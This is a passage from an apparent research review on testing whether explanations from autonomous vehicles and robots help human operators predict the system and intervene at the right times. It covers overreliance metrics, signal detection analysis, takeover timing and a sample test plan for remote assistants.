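| It changed a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| It reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 wrote it | 56% | 54% |
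| GPT-4 wrote it | 46% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 wrote it | 58% | 58% |

Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up, and less when the follow-up changed a condition they hadn't mentioned. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

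The gain in accuracy is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. If all the predictions were independent, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, so the true effect could be zero. Using the same questions in both phases might narrow that margin, but Hong and Roth don't report a margin of error.

The rise in confidence is much larger, but its cause is unclear. Everyone saw the explanations in the second phase, on questions they had already considered, and no group received an uninformative message for comparison. People might have become more confident because they looked at the questions again or simply because they had more text to read. The instructions also described the explanation as reasoning about the follow-up question, although the published example concerns the original question. Some participants may have taken the example's closing words, "So the answer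 is no", as GPT-4's answer to the follow-up.

### From text answers to vehicles and robots

These effects would probably differ in size for physical systems. The participants predicted single yes-or-no answers on unrelated topics, so what they learned from one explanation helped little with the next question. An operator sees the same controller many times, and a rule such as "40 seconds without moving" applies to every stopped vehicle. Explanations may therefore help operators more, as they did with the simulated rescue robots. Explanations also improved people's predictions about driving in the CW-Net online studies.

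Other differences make the operator's task harder. GPT-4 and the participants received the same question, but a vehicle may fail to detect a cyclist the operator can see. A backup system can also override the controller, and the operator may have only seconds to make a prediction.

The warning about confidence is more likely to carry over, because it concerns how people respond to plausible text. A vehicle's explanation can sound as convincing as GPT-4's, and Shymanski and colleagues found that people can be satisfied with an explanation that teaches them nothing. Anyone testing explanations should therefore expect operators' confidence to rise and check whether their accuracy does too.

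### Can language models replace participants?

Language models score answers faster than people do. *LingoQA* reports that human scoring took several days, while its judge took about ten seconds. Recent evidence from driving also suggests that models can grade answers much as experts do. In *An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving* (2026), the language model GLM-4.7 scored answers about what would have happened if a driver had acted differently. Three researchers in driving and traffic safety independently scored the same answers without knowing which model had written them. The paper concludes that GLM-4.7 reliably approximates expert judgement for large-scale evaluation.

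Results elsewhere are less consistent. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), none of the three model judges gave ratings that correlated significantly with those from a user study. The highest correlations were about 0.5, and the reported significance levels imply only about a dozen data points, so the test could easily have missed a real relationship. More worryingly, two judges agreed closely about which explanations were trustworthy, but the third's ratings had almost no correlation with either's. The explanation a company rates best could therefore depend on which judge it uses.

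A judge that matched human ratings perfectly would still have the weaknesses of those ratings. *ConSim* (2025) instead uses a language model to take the prediction test in a person's place. The model receives a description of the task and examples of another model's predictions, with or without explanations, and then predicts what that other model will output for new examples.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended this work on text classification, and found that explanations usually made little difference. In half of the test cases, the model being predicted had made a mistake, so always predicting the right answer would score 50%. On several datasets, the stand-ins scored over 70% with only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers. They must have guessed at least 40% of the model's mistakes without seeing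 any examples or explanations. On one set of questions about occupations, they did equally well whether the explanation linked dentists with "teeth" or, unhelpfully, with "professor".

Hiding the names of the answers created another problem, because the best-scoring "explanation" then just revealed the hidden name and gave no information about how the model worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including this kind of empty explanation as a baseline, using several stand-in models, and testing more cases where the model being explained makes mistakes.

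A stand-in for a remote assistant could take the same shortcut, correctly predicting from general knowledge that the vehicle will wait behind a queue without using the explanation. The remote assistant has general knowledge too, but may not ignore or misread the same explanations as the stand-in.

Hong and Roth's results show that a model can be a misleading stand-in for people. Their model judge's predictions matched people's only 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them, when random guesses would match about half the time. Explanations raised the accuracy of the stronger judge, GPT-4.1, by about 15 percentage points on average, compared with two for people. Part of this difference arises because the judges could decline to guess, which was scored as an error. In one typical condition, GPT-4.1's overall accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, but its accuracy on the questions it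 answered rose only from 84% to 89%. Newer models may match people better, but this needs testing.

Language models can show the same weaknesses as people. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used language models to stand in for people reading explanations of energy forecasts. The explanations didn't improve accuracy on any of five tasks, but they raised the models' confidence, and uninformative text had a similar effect. This resembles the human results, but the study had no human participants, so it is evidence only about models.

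The rescue-robot study offers some support for using stand-ins to compare explanations, since both GPT-4 and people usually predicted the robots' moves better with the tree-based explanations. But without information from the tree, GPT-4 tended to predict that a robot would stop to clear rubble, even when the robot was exploring. GPT-4 would be a poor substitute for an operator who didn't expect robots to do this.

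A good stand-in for the operator also has to account for what the operator can see. *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) describes a robot whose movements reveal its goal to anyone with a clear view. In one version, the person's view is blurred, so a language model standing in for that person should answer that they can't tell what the robot's goal is.

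*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls the usual defence of simulated participants "validate-then-simulate", in which researchers show that a model reproduces results from people, then use it where they have no human data. For operators, validation would have to show that the model benefits from the same explanations as people and makes similar mistakes. No driving or robotics study appears to have shown this yet. A company could still use a model to reject explanations that contradict the vehicle's log, then test the rest on its operators.

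## Testing whether operators intervene at the right times

An operator can correctly predict what a vehicle will do and still approve a bad plan, perhaps because approving it is quicker than checking it. Prediction tests miss this failure, so researchers have to count how often operators intervene when the system is right and when it is wrong.

### Counting acceptances and interventions

When the delivery vehicle proposes a path, the path is either sound or unsound, and the remote assistant either accepts or rejects it.

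| | Sound proposal | Unsound proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Operator accepts | Correct acceptance | Wrong acceptance (missed intervention) |
| Operator rejects | Needless intervention | Correct intervention |

The same table works for a safety driver, for whom leaving the automation in control counts as accepting.

Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's choice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting a wrong choice, and its rate is the share of wrong choices that operators accept. Underreliance is overriding a right choice, and its rate is the share of right choices that operators override. Both rates have to be low for reliance to be appropriate. How often operators agree with the system doesn't show whether they are relying on it appropriately. As *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out, people who go along with everything an accurate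 system suggests will perform well, but they are merely complying.

An operator who accepts a proposal might have chosen the same path unaided, so acceptance doesn't prove that the proposal influenced them. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) therefore argues for measuring people's decisions before and after they see the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers still can't infer reliance when a person's first decision already matches the advice. Asking operators to commit to an answer first also makes them study the scene, which may reduce overreliance by itself. It is safer to use a separate group that works without proposals as the comparison.

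Reviewers have to use the full recording to decide which proposals were sound, without knowing what the assistant answered. Safety drivers are harder to assess because a continuous drive has no fixed number of proposals, but researchers can count each approach to an obstacle as one event. They also shouldn't call a takeover needless just because nothing bad happened. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) cites interviews with 26 safety drivers who took over early because they had learned to expect faults. Rerunning the scene in simulation can show what the car would have done if the driver had waited.

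### Two hundred requests

In an invented example, assistants answer 200 requests from the delivery vehicle without seeing explanations and 200 comparable requests with explanations. In each set, 160 requests contain a sound proposal and 40 an unsound one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals accepted | 144 | 156 |
| Sound proposals rejected | 16 | 4 |
| Unsound proposals accepted | 20 | 30 |
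| Unsound proposals rejected | 20 | 10 |
| Correct decisions | 164 (82%) | 166 (83%) |

Accuracy rose slightly with the explanations, but wrong acceptances rose by half, taking overreliance from 50% to 75%. A company that looked only at accuracy would miss this. The 83% accuracy was also only three points better than the 80% that operators would have achieved by accepting every proposal without looking.

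Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell sound proposals from unsound ones from how willing they are to accept either. It assumes that each proposal gives the assistant an impression of how sound it is. Sound proposals make a better impression on average, but the two sets of impressions form overlapping bell curves of equal width. The assistant accepts any proposal whose impression is above some threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

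d′ = z(share of sound proposals accepted) − z(share of unsound proposals accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. For the two conditions:

without explanations: z(0.9) − z(0.5) = 1.28 − 0 = 1.28

with explanations: z(0.975) − z(0.75) = 1.96 − 0.67 = 1.29

The assistants were no better at telling the proposals apart. What moved was the threshold, which the theory measures as

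c = −½ × [z(share of sound proposals accepted) + z(share of unsound proposals accepted)]

A negative value means a tendency to accept. The value fell from −0.64 to −1.32, so the explanations only made people more likely to accept proposals. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses the same model and finds that accepting more advice improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can reduce it when the person is more accurate. In the invented case, accuracy rose a little because four out of five proposals were sound.

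Accuracy also gives a delayed parcel the same weight as a vehicle driving into danger. If a needless rejection does 1 unit of harm and a wrong acceptance does k units, the total harm is 16 + 20k without explanations and 4 + 30k with them.

| Cost of a wrong acceptance (k) | Total without explanations | Total with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26 | 19 |
| 1 | 36 | 34 |
| 1.2 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 216 | 304 |

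The explanations are worth having only if a wrong acceptance is less than 1.2 times as harmful as a needless rejection. That seems very unlikely when the operator is deciding whether to let a vehicle cross into oncoming traffic.

If wrong acceptances do ten times as much harm, assistants with the same d′ should be far more cautious, accepting only about 75 of the sound proposals and three or four of the unsound ones, for a total loss of about 120 units. Of the 304 units lost with explanations, roughly 184 therefore come from accepting too readily and the other 120 from being unable to reliably tell sound proposals from unsound ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates losses in a similar way. A stricter approval policy might recover much of the 184 units, but only better information or more skilled assistants can reduce the 120.

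### Explanations that raise acceptance

Real experiments have produced patterns much like the invented one. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that many studies that found explanations helpful had used an AI far more accurate than its users. In those studies, anything that made people agree with the AI more often would raise their scores. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering law school admission questions. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

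People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. When the words behind the AI's answer were also highlighted, people judged 88% correctly. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing confidence alone on any of the tasks. For beer reviews and admission questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to help people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. For book reviews, explanations instead raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because its mistakes there were easy to spot.

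Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, though their accuracy didn't improve significantly. For the delivery vehicle, this would mean showing evidence that the lorry is queueing as well as evidence that it has parked.

In a newer experiment that reports the full counts, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying used cars whether the prices in 16 listings were reasonable. The language model GPT-5.1 gave them advice that was right 75% of the time, according to three car experts. Some participants also saw the model's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications, some saw written explanations, and some saw both.

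| What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Advice with separate conclusions | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Advice with an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Advice with both | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Mishra and colleagues call the last column "appropriate reliance" and report that explanations significantly increased it. The middle columns are more informative. d′ is 0.31 for the top row and 0.38 for the bottom row, so people became only slightly better, if at all, at telling right advice from wrong. Mostly, they agreed with the advice more often. Even the best group would have done better by accepting all the advice, which was right 75% of the time.

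Explanations alone led people to accept correct advice about five percentage points more often and had no detectable effect on how often they rejected wrong advice. This result is milder than the one in the invented example, but each person saw only about four pieces of wrong advice, so the study could have missed a modest increase in overreliance.

Participants were also more inclined to accept the advice when they could see that the photographs and specifications agreed, although the researchers had chosen the listings so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Seeing that the two sources disagreed did not affect people's decisions. A message that "camera and radar agree" might likewise make a remote assistant more inclined to accept a system's advice. In a real vehicle, such agreement may be good evidence that the advice is right, but a company should check this before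 displaying the message.

### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) make the best case for explanations in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people often choose to overrely on AI after weighing the effort of checking its answer against the ease of agreeing. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. If reading the explanation takes as much effort as solving the problem, people may as well trust the AI.

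In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also showed its route as a highlighted line, and in others as a list of steps such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

The highlighted line made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which took a lot of effort to solve alone. The written steps didn't reduce it there, because people had to trace them through the maze one by one. In a smaller follow-up, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

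Overreliance was also lower when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. A robotaxi company that presses its assistants for short handling times may be giving them an incentive to overrely.

These results show that overreliance isn't inevitable, but a maze is an unusually favourable case. A route through a wall proves that the AI is wrong, and the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with such a proof. Most explanations don't make the AI's mistakes this easy to see. An assistant can read "Passing because the lorry has been still for 40 seconds" in three or four seconds and check it against the replay, but it can be true even when passing is wrong because the lorry is queueing for a traffic light. The highlighted words in the study by Bansal and colleagues were also easy to find in the review, but they could be real evidence for the wrong verdict.

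Making advice easy to check may not be enough, even when the explanation contains the clue. The students who chose between uncrewed vehicles didn't reject more wrong advice, even though a missing rain symbol sometimes showed that the advice was wrong. This is probably because a missing symbol is much harder to notice than a line through a wall, but the result still counts against the simple version of the theory.

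A narrower version of the theory is more useful to designers: an explanation should make the likely mistake visible. A path drawn over the video does this if the likely mistake is clipping the kerb. If the likely mistake is taking a queue for a parked lorry, a close-up of the road in front of the lorry would help more than a better-written sentence. Similarly, *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations raised trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while clickable sources discouraged people from accepting the wrong ones. The assistant's closest equivalent to a clickable source is a button that replays the last 40 seconds.

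### When the explanation is wrong

An explanation can also be wrong when the car drives correctly. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people simulated drives from a passenger's point of view, with spoken and written explanations. Each person saw nine situations three times with identical driving, once with an accurate explanation, once with the wrong reason, and once with both the wrong action and the wrong reason. For a car braking for a pedestrian, the three messages were "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road", "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road" and "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road".

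| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that people rated the driving lower when only the message had changed. That reaction is partly reasonable, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may predict the person's movements badly next time, even if it brakes correctly now. But if a separate narrator produced the message, the error might not reflect a problem with the controller, and the operator would be taking over from a car that was driving well. Confidence fell further when acting on the false message would have caused an accident.

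The experiment measured stated preferences, and participants could not take control. They also saw each situation three times, which made the errors easy to notice. Because the car always drove correctly, the results suggest that wrong explanations may cause needless interventions but can't show whether they cause missed ones. A more important case for safety is a sensible explanation of bad driving, such as "Waiting for a gap in traffic" from a car that has not detected a cyclist.

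### Takeover time, outcome and workload

Researchers usually time a takeover from the alert until the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way, according to Liang and colleagues. The time depends heavily on conditions. In one study they cite, young drivers with nothing else to do averaged 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Researchers should report the slowest 5% of drivers as well as the average. Outcomes improve when the warning gives drivers more time than they need, but get worse when it comes much too early.

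If a car doesn't detect its own failure, it gives no alert from which to time the driver's response. *From Awareness to Intent* tested such silent failures in a simulator. Each of its 48 drivers met six hazards without any alarm, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. One group had no extra display. The others saw the objects the car had detected, its planned path, or both, projected onto the view ahead. Showing detected objects improved drivers' reported situation awareness the most, while showing the path increased trust the most. The analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by improving situation awareness. Tests like this should time responses from when the hazard or the first clue to it becomes visible, and should count drivers who never respond as missed interventions. Excluding them would make a display look better as more of its slowest users failed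 to react.

A quick takeover isn't necessarily a safe one. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, in cars that steer and control their speed under the driver's supervision. They looked closely at 2,031 cases in which the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. Their measure of danger was time to collision:

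time to collision = distance to the vehicle ahead ÷ closing speed

A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of four seconds. In 78.5% of the cases, time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch to manual control than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch. Taking over didn't necessarily make things worse, since the gap was already shrinking and braking takes time to work. But a test that stops timing at the driver's first input will miss the most dangerous moment.

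An explanation might improve the takeover without making it faster. *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026) describes a simulator study in which 64 people used a basic display or an explanatory one. The explanatory display had no significant effect on takeover time, but variation in steering angle was 58% lower. Trust also rose sharply. The description suggests that the display may have calibrated trust, but a rise in trust can't show that without trials in which people should not have trusted the system.

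For robots, the outcome might be the area explored or the number of objects put in the right place. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) measured area explored, progress per alert, the share of alerts that succeeded, and workload. A robot that had learned when to ask explored more, with fewer alerts, than one that asked at a fixed threshold. The quality of the help also needs measuring. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote control stepped in when simulated robots stopped making progress, but the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the task.

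Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their own performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100. Worse performance gets a higher rating. The overall score is the average of the six ratings, which some researchers weight by asking people which scale in each pair mattered more.

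Workload means little unless it is considered alongside the outcome, because an operator who approves everything without looking also has a low workload. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured both. Its robot arm moves towards objects on its own and prompts the user to guide the grasp with a joystick. With this help, the arm succeeded more often than it did alone, and people reported a lower workload than when they controlled every movement.

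### A test plan for the delivery vehicle

A company could randomly assign its remote assistants to receive requests with explanations or with uninformative messages of the same length. The requests would be recordings, so a wrong answer would endanger nobody, and the assistants would have their normal screens and the normal 30 seconds to reply.

The test has to include some unsound proposals. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared ways of guiding vehicles through roadworks and found that people most liked choosing between suggested paths. But at least one suggested path was always correct, and the paper acknowledges that real systems may suggest poor ones. Unsound proposals also have to be rare, because people grow careless with a system that is nearly always right. If one in five were unsound, as in the earlier example, anyone would stay suspicious. At a more realistic rate of 2%, each assistant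 has to handle 1,000 requests to see 20 unsound proposals, which takes a little over eight hours, or five sessions of 200 requests.

Spreading the test over several days also shows whether people stop reading the explanations or learn when to distrust them. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) tested 74 people over three days. The company should compare wrong acceptances in the first and last sessions, because an average across all sessions could hide a steady rise.

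The participants should be working assistants, or at least have finished the same training. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices tended to wait for obvious signs, such as a stopped robot, while an experienced operator stepped in because the robot was navigating inefficiently. Some novices changed their approach during the study, which is another reason not to test people on their first day.

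The number of unsound proposals determines how much the test can detect. With only 40 in each condition, as in the invented example, the 25-point rise in overreliance has a margin of error of about 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, the company would need about 385 unsound proposals per condition if every answer were independent. They aren't, because some assistants accept more readily than others. The usual correction multiplies the number by

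1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of unsound proposals each assistant sees and ρ is the correlation between one assistant's answers. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the correction is 2.9, which brings the total to about 1,120 proposals, or 56 assistants per condition. Detecting a rise to 65% would take only about 25. For comparison, Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at a time, so a small company might have to test each assistant in both conditions or pool its results with others.

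Before the test begins, the company should decide how much weight to give each kind of error and the largest increase in overreliance it would tolerate. It should release the explanations only if they reduce the weighted total of errors and the upper end of the confidence interval for the increase in overreliance is below that limit.

Proposals that could injure someone also need an absolute limit on how often assistants accept them. If assistants reject all of 300 such proposals, the company can be about 95% confident that assistants would accept fewer than 1% of similar ones, provided the answers are independent. If assistants accept even a few, better explanations probably won't fix the problem, and the vehicle shouldn't be able to carry out such a proposal on one person's approval.

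After release, the company can keep mixing recorded unsound requests into normal shifts. Suppose that before the explanations were introduced, assistants wrongly accepted 50% of unsound proposals that would cause only delay. The company could withdraw the explanations if assistants wrongly accept 63 or more of these requests in a batch of 100. If the true rate were still 50%, this would happen by chance in about 0.6% of batches, or about 6% of the time over ten batches. If the rate had risen to 75%, a single batch would almost certainly reach 63. The company should suspend the explanations without waiting for the batch to finish if a wrong acceptance puts someone in danger on the road.
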